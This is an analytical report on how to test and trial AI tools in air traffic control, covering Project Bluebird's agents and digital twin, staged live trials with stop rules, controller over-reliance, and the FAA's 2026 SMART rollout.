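Even that may be optimistic. Instructors agree more easily on how to rank runs when some are excellent and others poor, but a regulator most needs them to agree about runs close to the pass mark. The published figures also cover only the instructors' scores, not the assessor's final verdict. Several assessors would have to judge the same reports independently to test whether they reach the same verdict.

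NATS can tolerate some inconsistency in the marking of its trainees, because a trainee who barely passes the Basic course still faces advanced training and further assessment before controlling live traffic alone. An AI agent would not face similar steps unless the regulator required them.

### How accurate the simulator is

The exercises run in BluebirdDT, Project Bluebird's digital twin of the en route airspace around London. It can replay or simulate real traffic, using records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. For MBT, it reproduces the Medway sector and the way the college simulator moves aircraft. If the copy were inaccurate, a conflict that NATS had designed into an exam might disappear, or a new one might appear.

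The researchers checked the copy against logs of trainees' runs from November 2024 to June 2025. They gave the simulated aircraft the same instructions at the same times and measured how far each one strayed from its recorded path. Instructors advised that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts between aircraft.

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within both limits | Average sideways error | Average vertical error |
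|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The average errors are far smaller than the separation minima. The limits are looser than they look, because two aircraft that are each 2.5 miles out in opposite directions change the gap between them by the full 5 miles. The team checked by hand whether each aircraft outside the limits affected the conflicts. Pepper and colleagues also found that average errors in all 31 practice exercises were well within the limits.

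These comparisons leave out aircraft that received types of instruction BluebirdDT and its agents don't use. They show that BluebirdDT accurately reproduces most of the college's simulator, which is enough for a fair exam, but they don't show that the college's simulator behaves like real traffic.

The twin's separate model of real traffic has weaker support. In the comparison for descending Boeing 737-800s, it cut the average airspeed error from 23 knots to 17 and nearly halved the error in descent rate. But the test week began on 1 July 2019, and *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* gives July to September 2019 as the model's training period. If the comparison used the same version of the model, the results may be better than they would be on data it wasn't trained on. A week from another season or year would be a better test. The Bluebird researchers don't yet claim to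 have assured the twin for its intended use.

### What the test leaves out

MBT doesn't assess communication or human factors, so an agent that was satisfactory in all four remaining areas would still not have met the full trainee standard. Agents send instructions to the simulator as text, and it accepts several at once. A human controller has a single radio frequency, waits for each pilot to read an instruction back and corrects any mistakes. An agent could therefore handle a busy half-hour by issuing more instructions than a controller would have time to speak.

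Some of the other omissions would matter in daily work. Exit agreements with neighbouring sectors are set in advance, so agents don't have to negotiate them. Agents also don't have to follow the convention that eastbound and westbound flights use different levels. Developers can switch off the wind if an agent can't cope with it.

Trainees also take the exam early, in an artificial sector, and need much more training before working alone in a real one. For real sectors, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* proposes that an agent should never lose separation and should match experienced controllers on other measures. Whether an agent meets that standard is closer to what a service provider would need to know.

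Outside researchers can't repeat the test, because the exercises belong to NATS and are confidential. NATS also trains the human candidates and helps develop the agents. The separate assessor gives some protection against bias, but an assessor from outside the project would make a pass more convincing. The researchers had instructors score trainees' runs alongside the agents' runs, but published only how well the instructors agreed. Publishing the trainees' grades too would show how far Hawk is behind the trainees.

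Three runs are too few to show that an agent is reliable. Even if all three were free of serious faults, the agent could make one in up to 63 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence. Clean runs on all 12 versions of the exam would lower that limit to 22 percent, and clean runs on 59 different exercises would bring it below 5 percent. With seven instructors watching each half-hour run, 59 runs would take about 207 hours of their time, plus the work of writing the extra exercises. A service provider could manage this, and it is very little compared with the decades of live traffic that a small trial would need to study rare events. A regulator could reasonably ask for it before a tool that proposes instructions is tried with live traffic.

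### Later agents and the open simulator

Project Bluebird has developed five agents that it considers mature, but only Hawk and Falcon have published MBT grades. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, from November 2026, reports no further round of grading. The controllers in that study still often thought the two agents fell short of good practice. They couldn't see why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. One controller became steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

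A newer rules-based agent, Mallard, is designed to deal with the weakness that made Hawk fail. Before it issues an instruction, it simulates up to an hour of traffic, with different winds, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. It works only in airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes, which makes its task simpler than Hawk's. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports trials on only a few MBT exercises and leaves the full assessment for later. It also lists the four graded areas as safety, planning, coordination and interpretability, whereas Hawk and Falcon received grades for controlling and none for interpretability. Nobody can compare agents' results properly if the graded areas change from one agent to the next.

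Agents that learn by trial and error are further from taking the exam. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained agents to guide one or two aircraft through an artificial sector. At first, an agent steering two aircraft averaged 113 instructions in half an hour, far more than pilots would accept. A penalty for frequent instructions reduced this to 14.5, and merging strings of small turns, such as seven of 10 degrees each, into single instructions reduced it to 7.2. The agents separated pairs of aircraft only by turning them, and practised climbs and descents with one aircraft at a time. An MBT exam requires both skills at once, in a sector with more traffic.

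Project Bluebird's learning agent is still in simulation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about the project, describes an agent that has qualified through MBT and is starting a supervised trial over London, but it presents this as a plausible near-future scenario.

The twin has developed faster than the exam. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform developed from the twin to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Aerospace America reported that the project also planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive live traffic data.

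Carvell and colleagues promised an open sector about as realistic as Medway, with a set of scenarios that anyone could use. By June 2026 Project Bluebird had released part of this as *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the twin with artificial airspace, tools for training agents and a competition for developers. Outside teams, including later entrants to the market, can now build agents and compare them in the same simulator. The release doesn't include an open version of the graded exam, and anyone who wants an MBT grade still needs qualified instructors to mark the runs.

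## Collecting data from live traffic

Simulator exercises test an AI adviser only on traffic that its testers wrote. In a live sector, radar data can arrive late, and pilots pass on information by radio that never reaches the software. A provider can introduce the tool in stages, each adding a little more risk but supplying data that the previous stage couldn't. Project Bluebird's researchers were considering a similar sequence in 2023, when Silicon UK reported that shadow trials might lead to several years of operational trials with controllers.

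European and American rules don't set out such stages for AI tools. The conditions below are one suggestion for the two-sector trial, assuming that the adviser makes 40 proposals a day there.

| Stage | Condition for starting | What the team records | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the adviser runs on live data, but nobody controlling traffic sees its output | Clean runs in Machine Basic Training or a similar exam; a fixed software version; a live feed that matches the archive | Inputs, proposals and what controllers actually did | Old or missing data that the adviser fails to flag; a fifth bad proposal |
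| Advice to four controllers in quiet periods | At most four bad proposals in 3,000 | Each response, its timing and the reason; workload | A loss of separation after an accepted proposal; an unflagged data fault; the judgement of the controller or safety officer |
| Limited operational use: all twenty controllers, on randomised days | Simulator tests in which controllers catch enough planted errors | The same, plus alerts and lead times on days with and without the adviser | Any of the above, or four last-minute alerts in a month on adviser days |
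| Wider use | A year's data that rule out a tripling of alerts | The automatic log everywhere, with detailed review of a sample | Any sector that passes its own limit |

A proposal counts as bad if it would have created a new conflict. Collecting 3,000 proposals takes 75 days, and if no more than four are bad, the true rate of bad proposals is below about one in 330, with 95 percent confidence. An adviser whose true rate is one in 1,000 would pass this test about 82 percent of the time. But 75 days cover only one season, so a team that starts in January should keep collecting shadow data through the summer thunderstorms.

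### Bluebird's one-way feed

Project Bluebird planned a shadow trial for 2026. As Karp and Iannotta describe it, an AI agent would receive the live positions and trajectories of aircraft, then send its instructions to digital copies of those aircraft in the project's simulated airspace. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty at Swanwick, NATS's centre in southern England.

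The flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way connection. They would pass to servers in the same building, then to NATS's nearby corporate centre and into a commercial cloud, where the researchers work. "There's no way in," Richard Cannon of NATS told Karp and Iannotta. A faulty agent, or an intruder in the cloud, would have no route back to the systems that controllers use. The arrangement also protects the comparison between the agent and the controllers, because the controllers can't see the agent's choices and copy them.

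It is unclear whether the shadow trial has run, and the project does not appear to have published any results from one. NATS expected to have the hardware and software in place by Easter 2025. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* reported that the project had recently gained access to live data, but still described the trial as an aim. NATS's March 2026 update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, covers the project's prizes but gives no trial results. Later that year, NATS showed Bluebird to European visitors at its research lab without mentioning a shadow trial.

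In an interview in *Exploring the potential of AI*, from CANSO, the trade association for service providers, Cannon says that agents failed a "live trial". He is referring to the training-college exam, not a trial in live traffic. He also says that the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and that this made its planning worse. Speed would also matter in live traffic, so a shadow trial should record how long each proposal took to compute, because a good turn may no longer be good if it arrives a minute late.

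The live feed also needs checking. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* recommends one warning when live data are too old and another when traffic moves outside the conditions the developers built the system for. It also recommends comparing the live stream with the archived record of the same period. If an aircraft is at 34,000 feet in one and 35,000 feet in the other, the team has found a data fault that it could otherwise have blamed on the AI.

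### When the controller does something else

Suppose two aircraft are converging. At 10:02 the adviser, in shadow mode, proposes turning the first one left. The controller, who can't see this proposal, tells the second to descend at 10:04, and the aircraft pass safely. The recording shows that the controller's plan worked. It can't show what would have happened after the turn, because the traffic after 10:04 results from the controller's decision.

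The main limit of shadow mode is that the team learns the outcome of a proposal only when the controller does much the same thing, which is most likely when the conflict is easy. Disagreements would provide the most useful evidence, because in those cases the adviser might be better than the controller, or dangerous, but the team never observes the outcomes of those proposals.

An agent that controls a whole sector, like Bluebird's, would be managing different traffic from the controller after their first disagreement. If it makes the same choice as the controller nine times in ten, and the sector needs 20 instructions in half an hour, the chance that they agree on all 20 is only 12 percent. An adviser that looks at one conflict at a time can start afresh from the real positions, so its errors don't build up.

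Shadow mode works much better for tools that only detect things. At Heathrow, NATS invested £2.5 million in a camera-based tower laboratory with 20 ultra-high-definition cameras, according to Airport Technology. The airport's real tower, about 87 metres tall, can be in cloud while the runways below are clear. Controllers then rely on radar, and the airport loses 20 percent of its landing capacity. Searidge Technologies' AI system, Aimee, tracks each arriving aircraft on camera and alerts the controller when the aircraft has left the runway. Aimee's output doesn't affect whether the aircraft has left, so the team can check every answer.

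NATS planned to study more than 50,000 arrivals and give the findings to the CAA. Even if the system were correct on 50,000 arrivals, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate at one false "clear" in about 17,000 landings. At Heathrow's roughly 650 arrivals a day, that would be one every 26 days. The tool is also meant for low cloud. If one arrival in 20 came in those conditions, only 2,500 of the observations would be directly relevant, and the limit would be one in about 830. Airport Technology's article, published at the launch some years ago, gives no accuracy figures. It is unclear whether the system has since guided landings at Heathrow.

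### Continuing the disagreement in simulation

For an adviser, the team can copy the traffic into a simulator at the moment of disagreement and simulate the proposed turn. Bluebird's digital twin can do this. According to Pepper and colleagues, a user picks one or more sectors for an agent to control, while traffic elsewhere follows its recorded or live path. When an aircraft comes under the control of a chosen sector, the simulator takes over its movement until it leaves the airspace.

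The team should simulate both plans many times, varying the winds, climb rates and delays before the pilot acts. Comparing a simulated turn with the controller's real result would mix differences in the quality of the plans with errors in the simulator. Simulating the controller's plan as well lets many of those errors cancel out, because they affect both plans. The team can then use the real result to check whether the simulator predicted it.

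The simulation can be trusted further ahead for some manoeuvres than for others. For a descending Boeing 737-800, the Bluebird model's average error of 566 feet a minute would add up to more than the 1,000-foot separation minimum within two minutes. The model also doesn't yet use an aircraft's own radar track to detect that it is heavier or slower than others of its type.

People are harder to simulate than aircraft. Suppose the proposed turn brings an aircraft to the sector boundary two minutes later than it really arrived. In the next sector, a recorded aircraft climbs through the late aircraft's level, because nothing was in the way in the real traffic. The simulator reports a conflict that the next sector's controller would have prevented. It can also hide a problem if a recorded aircraft happens to turn away from a conflict its controller never saw. Simulating a controller who reacts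 to the traffic would help, but the result would then depend on how realistic that controller is.

Some disagreements can't be simulated. Bluebird's twin did not yet support holding patterns or conditional instructions, such as one to reach a given speed 12 miles before a waypoint. The twin also treated "this speed or greater" as that exact speed. Controllers use holding mostly when there is too much traffic ahead, so leaving out cases that involve holding would remove some of the busiest periods from the results. The team should publish how many disagreements it couldn't simulate and what kind of traffic they came from.

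### What to log

Once controllers see the advice, the record has to include the controller's decision on each proposal. In the invented entry below, a controller in the eastern sector rejects a proposal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input data | Radar positions 4 seconds old; wind forecast from 12:00; no storm data |
| Software version | 2.3.1, with the settings approved for the trial |
| Situation | Flight A level at 35,000 feet; flight B climbing through 24,000 to 37,000. Predicted to pass 3 nautical miles apart at the same level at 14:13 |
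| Advice | Turn A right 5 degrees |
| Time shown | 14:02:10 |
| Response | Rejected at 14:02:31. At 14:02:40 the controller told B to stop its climb at 34,000 feet |
| Reason | Storm to the south, reported by another pilot |
| Observed outcome | Aircraft 1,000 feet apart as they crossed. B resumed its climb at 14:15, three minutes late |
| Simulated outcome of the advice | Separation kept in 996 of 1,000 runs, but the simulator had no storm |
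| Review | Sound proposal for the data it had; storm information missing |

The adviser lacked information about the storm that the controller had received by radio. Without that reason, this entry could be read as a controller losing three minutes by refusing a sound proposal, as a developer might assume, or as a controller catching a bad one, as a sceptic might. The remedy is to give the adviser storm data or to warn controllers that it has none. Retraining the model on the same inputs would not help.

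The times matter because controllers often act before they have read the advice. If this controller had begun speaking to B at 14:02:08, the proposal would have appeared too late for the controller to accept or reject it, and the log should mark it as overtaken. Otherwise an adviser that repeats what controllers have already decided would have a high acceptance rate. The log should also have a category for changed proposals, such as a turn of 10 degrees in place of 5.

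Asking controllers for a reason only after a rejection would distort the results, because it makes accepting less work. A fairer method is to ask about a random sample of acceptances and rejections after the shift, with a replay to help the controller remember. For the other decisions, an optional one-touch code is enough.

The team should also keep the radio recordings. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* describes a common error in which the system records "descend when ready" as "descend now" by default. Bluebird's researchers correct for this by measuring how long each pilot waited, because checking the audio would be impractical for millions of flights, though it is manageable for a trial with 40 proposals a day. Keeping the complete traffic picture as well as the advice would let the team run a later version of the software on the same traffic.

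### How advice changes controllers

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the teaching case based on Bluebird, describes a hypothetical trial in which an agent advises one controller on live traffic. The controller keeps full authority, a dedicated safety officer watches, and the system records every recommendation and response. According to the case, even effective automation can turn controllers into passive monitors who lose awareness of the traffic and can't step in quickly. Explanations might keep them engaged, but reading them takes attention away from the radar.

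Asking controllers how much they trust the adviser won't show whether they rely on it too much, because in the earlier study of an imperfect adviser, trust fell but dependence didn't. Handling advice also takes time. If each awkward proposal takes 20 seconds, as one did in Hah and colleagues' study, six in a busy hour would take up two minutes of a controller's attention.

Over-reliance is most dangerous when the adviser is wrong, which is rare if the adviser is good. If one proposal in 1,000 were bad and the adviser ran on half the days, the two sectors would see about seven bad proposals a year, and each of the twenty controllers would meet one roughly every three years. Controllers who catch only 85 percent of bad proposals would still catch all seven in about one year out of three, so a year of live traffic with no misses is weak evidence that they are checking.

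Nobody should plant false advice in live traffic, but a team can do it in a simulator. If each controller meets ten planted errors, the group meets 200. A group that catches 95 percent would miss about 10, and one that catches 85 percent would miss about 30. That difference is too large to put down to chance unless a few individuals account for most of it. However, the test would overstate how well controllers normally catch errors, because someone who meets several in a week starts looking for them. Hiding one error in each routine refresher session would be slower but closer to real conditions.

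Live data can still show signs that controllers are relying too heavily on the adviser. If checking a turn against nearby traffic takes ten seconds in the simulator, acceptances within two seconds deserve a review. The reviewer needs to ask the controllers about them, because some will have already chosen the same turn. If controllers resolve conflicts later on the randomised days without the adviser than they did before the trial, they may be losing the habit of looking for them.

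### Maastricht's different route

EUROCONTROL wants to avoid a stage at which controllers mainly watch a machine make decisions. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* (Hendrickx) describes two routes to full automation. In the first, software gradually takes over more functions in all traffic, which makes a period of passive monitoring inevitable. Maastricht chose the second for ARGOS, which would fully automate basic situations first and then widen the range of traffic it handles, while controllers deal with the complex cases.

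Under the initial requirements, aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart now, and must be predicted to be at least 6 miles apart in one minute and 8 miles apart in eight minutes. The margin grows because later positions are less certain. ARGOS would send some instructions to the cockpit by data link and then check the response. For a change of level, for example, it would compare the level it sent with the one selected on board. These checks would also give a trial a reliable record of whether crews carried out each instruction.

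This route moves the risk of over-reliance to the handover. If traffic picks up at five in the morning after a quiet night, a controller who hasn't been directing the basic traffic has to take it over just as it becomes difficult. A trial of ARGOS should therefore measure how early the system detects that traffic is no longer basic, and how long controllers need to rebuild their picture of it. Hendrickx lists sorting basic from other traffic among the advanced requirements, along with a machine-learning model of climb rates and speeds. If EUROCONTROL adds that model, part of ARGOS could come under EASA's AI proposal even though its instructions are chosen by hand-built rules.

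The slides show a prototype, version 2.19, and Hendrickx stresses that controllers took part from the start. In its plans for 2026, EUROCONTROL mentions exploring automation at Maastricht only in general terms. It does not appear to have published trial results for ARGOS, so there is no evidence yet on whether the system's approach works better than giving controllers advice.

### Limited use and the decision to stop

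Limited operational use restricts where and when the tool can affect traffic. In Operation Blue Skies, a current trial of contrail avoidance over the eastern North Atlantic, AI models identify where small changes of altitude would do most to prevent warming contrails, and controllers pass the changes to crews through normal channels. Tests are due on about 20 to 40 days in each of two winters, starting with 2026–27, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*. International Airport Review reports that they will take place when traffic is lighter, and that around 10,000 flights a year are expected to cross the airspace during trial hours. Quiet periods leave controllers more time to correct a mistake, but the results won't show how the method works when controllers are busy.

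For the two-sector adviser, a single loss of separation after an accepted proposal should pause the trial until investigators know the cause. Last-minute alerts need a different rule because some will occur anyway. At the earlier rate of two per 1,000 sector-hours, the team would expect about one a month on adviser days. The table compares three possible limits.

| Pause if a month has at least | Chance of a false alarm within a year if the adviser changes nothing | Chance of a pause within three months if it triples alerts |
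|---|---|---|
| 3 alerts | 61% | 91% |
| 4 alerts | 19% | 71% |
| 5 alerts | 4% | 43% |

Four is a reasonable compromise. A limit of three would probably interrupt a harmless trial, and staff who have seen several false alarms may stop taking them seriously. A limit of five would, more often than not, leave a dangerous adviser running for over three months. The team should write its chosen limit into the protocol. It shouldn't end the trial early because the first months look good, since a lucky run would then become the official result.

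Someone also needs the authority to act on the rule. The Bluebird teaching case includes an oversight board in its imagined trial, but leaves open who may halt the trial and on what grounds. In the two sectors, any controller should be able to switch off the advice at their own position, and the supervisor should be able to switch it off for the whole shift. Restarting after a pause should require approval from a board that includes neither the supplier nor the manager responsible for the trial's schedule.

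As the system spreads to new sectors, its software will eventually be updated. A new version can run in shadow mode while controllers continue to use the old one. The team can then review where the two versions disagree, which is much faster than repeating the whole trial. If the new version changes how often or when advice appears, controllers also need to try it in the simulator, because they may react to it differently.

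### Reports that only controllers can make

Logs cannot record that a controller nearly accepted a bad turn, or realized at the end of a shift that they had stopped scanning one corner of the sector. The team learns this only if controllers report it, and they have good reason not to if a report could lead to discipline. Suppose controllers nearly accept 20 bad proposals over a few years and report 12 of them. If a manager then punished someone for such a report, the next 20 might produce only four reports, and the count would fall by two-thirds without any improvement in safety.

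Fear also changes the behaviour that the trial is meant to measure. Controllers who expect blame for accepting bad advice will reject more advice, while those who think managers are ranking them by acceptance rate will accept more. The provider should keep the trial's data out of performance reviews and let controllers report in confidence to someone outside their line of management. Each report should still include the time of the event, so that analysts can match it to the log before removing names.

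EU Regulation 376/2014, which the UK also kept, already generally stops employers from penalising staff for honest mistakes they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. In the United States, the FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA, run a voluntary, non-punitive reporting programme called ATSAP. But an AI trial collects far more than incident reports, possibly including response times, eye movements and voice recordings for every shift, and controllers need to know who can see this data.

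A written agreement with the union before the trial is the most practical way to settle this. It affects who takes part as well as what they report. If half of the twenty controllers drawn by lot declined because they distrusted the recording, the trial would be left with the ten most comfortable with the technology. Union representatives can also help write the reason codes, since they know why controllers reject instructions that look sensible on paper.

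The union has interests such as jobs and staffing levels, and the provider has an interest in a successful trial. A joint panel of managers and union representatives could therefore review the disputed entries, with an outside controller who has no ties to either side and doesn't know whose shift is being reviewed.

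## A worked judgement: the US rollout of SMART in 2026

The FAA expanded its SMART system from a regional launch to national use in 50 days this autumn. SMART is a flow management tool, so bad advice from it is less immediately dangerous than a bad turn from the conflict-resolution adviser in the two-sector example. The FAA has published one main result, a saving of time and fuel on 180 flights. This result suggests that SMART can find better routes for some flights, but it gives no information about safety, and outsiders can't check the size of the saving.

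### What SMART does

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed the airspace's capacity. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

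If storms over Ohio are likely to push too many afternoon flights into one sector, a specialist might recommend a more northerly route for the Boston flight to Chicago. Managers at the en route centre could accept or refuse. If they accept, controllers still keep the flight apart from other aircraft, as they would have on the old route. SMART has no part in deciding whether to stop the flight's climb below a crossing aircraft.

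The FAA expects much of the benefit to come from handling weather more precisely. It now closes airspace around storms in "large, rectangular boxes", according to a government fact sheet quoted in ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). Storms are irregular and often have narrow gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, and SMART would give planners a clearer picture of them. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure.

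### From three vendors to 22 centres

In May, Thales, Palantir and the start-up Air Space Intelligence (ASI) were working on the project. According to *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026), Thales and ASI said the project aimed to reduce congestion before it occurs, leaving second-by-second decisions to controllers. In June the FAA awarded ASI the 12-year, $875 million contract, which averages about $73 million a year. The FAA does not appear to have published any comparison of the three companies' tools. If it ran them on the same recorded traffic, the results would be some of the best evidence available.

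On 21 September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford launched SMART for limited use around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. More than two dozen lawmakers asked them on 9 October to pause it. Four days later, in a separate request, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to audit the FAA's safety risk management for SMART, the measures it uses to judge the system, and its deployment strategy (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

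The FAA expanded SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on 10 November. Three days later, a telecommunications failure led the agency to stop departures nationwide. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART before the expansion, and wanted an answer by 30 November. The FAA said it would respond to them directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. By 5 December, neither a reply nor a GAO decision on the audit appeared to be public.

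It is unclear whether the FAA expanded SMART ahead of its own plan. In their October letter, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and her colleagues wrote that they understood a 90-day evaluation would come before national deployment. An evaluation of that length, starting at the launch, would have ended on 20 December, 40 days after the expansion. But her press release, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026), referred to plans to expand nationwide within 90 days, which would mean the FAA kept to its plan.

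By expanding everywhere at once, the FAA also lost the chance to make a useful comparison. It could have added a few centres at a time, in random order, and used those still waiting as a baseline. Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would now have to account for the ground stop, which disrupted traffic across the country in the first week of national use.

### What the 180 reroutes show

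The FAA reported on 10 November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is 3.6 reroutes a day, and a total saving of 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. The three Washington-area airports together handle roughly 2,000 takeoffs and landings a day. Averaged over all of them, the time saved is about one second each, which is too little to confirm from the airports' overall delay statistics.

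The FAA did not explain in its announcement what it compared the rerouted flights with. Suppose a storm blocks a flight's usual route and the standard detour adds 25 minutes. SMART finds a gap that adds only 15, and the FAA records a saving of 10. But traffic managers also look for gaps without SMART. If they would have found this one half the time, SMART would save five minutes on average. As with the adviser, the baseline should be the existing service, including the skill of its traffic managers.

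A Boeing 737 burns very roughly 750 gallons an hour in cruise, or 125 in 10 minutes. The lower figure of 80 gallons could mean that many of the flights used smaller regional jets, or that some of the 10 minutes were saved on the ground. Passengers benefit from time saved on the ground too, but only time saved in the air reduces the traffic that controllers have to handle.

The selection of flights is also unclear. The specialists chose which recommendations to send, and local managers chose which to accept, so several people had already judged the 180 cases worthwhile. The FAA gave no figures for rejected recommendations and did not report what happened to other flights, although a reroute that relieves one sector can delay aircraft in the next.

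One of the FAA's examples makes the selection harder to understand. The agency credits SMART with saving 42 minutes on a flight from Tampa to Dallas, but neither city is near Washington, and the direct route between them runs along the Gulf coast. Either the 180 flights came from far more traffic than that of three airports, or the agency has results from other flights that it has not reported. The average could also depend on a few large savings. If 40 of the 180 flights had each saved 42 minutes, the other 140 would have saved less than a minute each on average.

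The FAA may also have changed its main measure. In October it said SMART's first use was rescheduling cancelled flights, but the November result was about reroutes. The FAA could have had a good reason, such as a mild autumn with few cancellations. A protocol written before the launch would show whether it chose the measure before or after it saw the data.

The result came with no measure of safety. Besides losses of separation, the FAA could count how often a sector exceeded its traffic limit after a reroute, and how many rerouted flights had to hold or divert. Routes through gaps in storms need particular attention, because a gap that is open when a specialist recommends it may have closed by the time the aircraft arrive an hour later. Several crews would then need new routes from the same controller at once.

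Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem of this kind, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/180 by the rule of three, or about 1.7 percent per reroute. If each of the 22 centres rerouted flights at the Washington rate, there would be about 79 reroutes a day, and a failure rate of 1.7 percent would mean about nine problems a week. National use could also provide much better evidence. At 79 a day, the FAA would reach 3,000 reroutes in 38 days, and if none of them caused a problem, the bound would fall to 0.1 percent.

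Flights sent around the same storm are not independent, so if the 180 reroutes came from only 15 days of bad weather, it would be safer to count days rather than flights. If none of those 15 days had a problem, the upper bound on the share of bad-weather days with a problem would be about 18 percent.

| Test of a sound trial | What the FAA appears to have published by early December |
|---|---|
| A specific claim, fixed in advance | General aims, such as fewer delays |
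| A baseline | None stated |
| A rule for choosing flights | None |
| Results for rejected advice | None |
| Safety measures | None with the 180-flight result |
| A limit that would stop the rollout | None |
| Independent review | None, though lawmakers have asked for an audit |

The FAA could have measured the time saving properly with about the same number of flights. Each time a specialist had a recommendation ready, a coin toss could have decided whether to send it or only record it. If flight times varied with a standard deviation of 20 minutes around the forecast, the number of flights needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-minute saving would be

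2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63

That is 126 flights in total. The trial would need more if managers refused many of the recommendations or if the same storms affected several flights. Its only downside would be some delay to flights for which the FAA withheld recommendations. A test this small would reveal little about rare safety problems.

### The FAA's and the company's case

Specialists check SMART's output, the command centre decides what to pass on, and local managers can refuse it. Controllers remain responsible for separation. At the launch, Duffy said, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." He later called SMART essentially "dumb AI". *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that controllers can follow or ignore the recommendations.

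Safety is also a reason to use such a tool soon. If SMART helps traffic managers spread out flights before a sector fills up, controllers will have fewer aircraft to separate at the busiest times. A good flow tool could also give hours of warning of an unsustainable arrival rate like the one the NTSB cited in the Washington collision. Bedford expects better tools to lead to much better decisions. If SMART works as well as he believes, a pause would delay these safety benefits.

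The FAA has partly persuaded at least one critic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who called for an immediate suspension on the day of the launch. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that "a good conversation" with Bedford then eased some of Beyer's worries. Beyer still co-led the October letter and wants controllers' feedback and independently verified testing.

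Human checks are a good reason to expect less harm from SMART than from a tool that instructs aircraft, but how much they help depends on whether each person really checks. Suppose three people in turn each catch 80 percent of the bad recommendations that reach them. Then 0.8 percent would get past all three. If the second and third mostly trust the first and catch only 20 percent each, 12.8 percent would get through. The manager at a local facility may also know things that the specialists in Washington don't, such as which controller is new to a sector. The FAA could show how much this knowledge adds by publishing how often managers refuse advice and why.

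It also matters who can refuse a recommendation. By the time a controller sees the extra flights, a manager has already accepted the reroute, and managing those flights is harder than rejecting a suggestion on a screen. In October the lawmakers asked whether staff can override a recommendation after local leaders have accepted it, and how the FAA records any override.

### The ground stop of 13 November

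The available evidence suggests that the FAA's telecommunications network caused the ground stop, although the timing drew attention to SMART. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* dates the technical problem to about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the ground stop began at around 3:54 and ended at 8:15. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. Radar data and communications became inconsistent, though neither failed completely, and at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers.

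Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers. Duffy said that older analogue systems had problems while recently installed digital equipment kept working. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026) cites sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage. The two accounts are compatible, and neither involves SMART. ASI said that neither its products, including SMART, nor its integration with the FAA had caused the stop. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI but were still looking into the underlying cause.

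The FAA and ASI both have an interest in clearing SMART, but their explanation makes technical sense. Duffy said that SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the main computer systems that approach and en route controllers use. The FAA made the narrower claim that SMART does not feed information directly into the control system. SMART must get its flight data from somewhere, so data may well flow from the control system to SMART. If so, a one-way link like the one NATS planned for Project Bluebird would be a sensible precaution.

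This separation protects controllers' equipment if SMART crashes, but bad advice from SMART can still reach controllers through other people. The FAA's answer on the ground stop is therefore convincing, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over testing.

The outage could also help answer the lawmakers' October question about how SMART performs with degraded data and during outages. Some of its 200 data streams may have become late or wrong that afternoon. It would be a good result if SMART warned the specialists that its data were unreliable, and a serious fault if it kept showing a clear but outdated picture.

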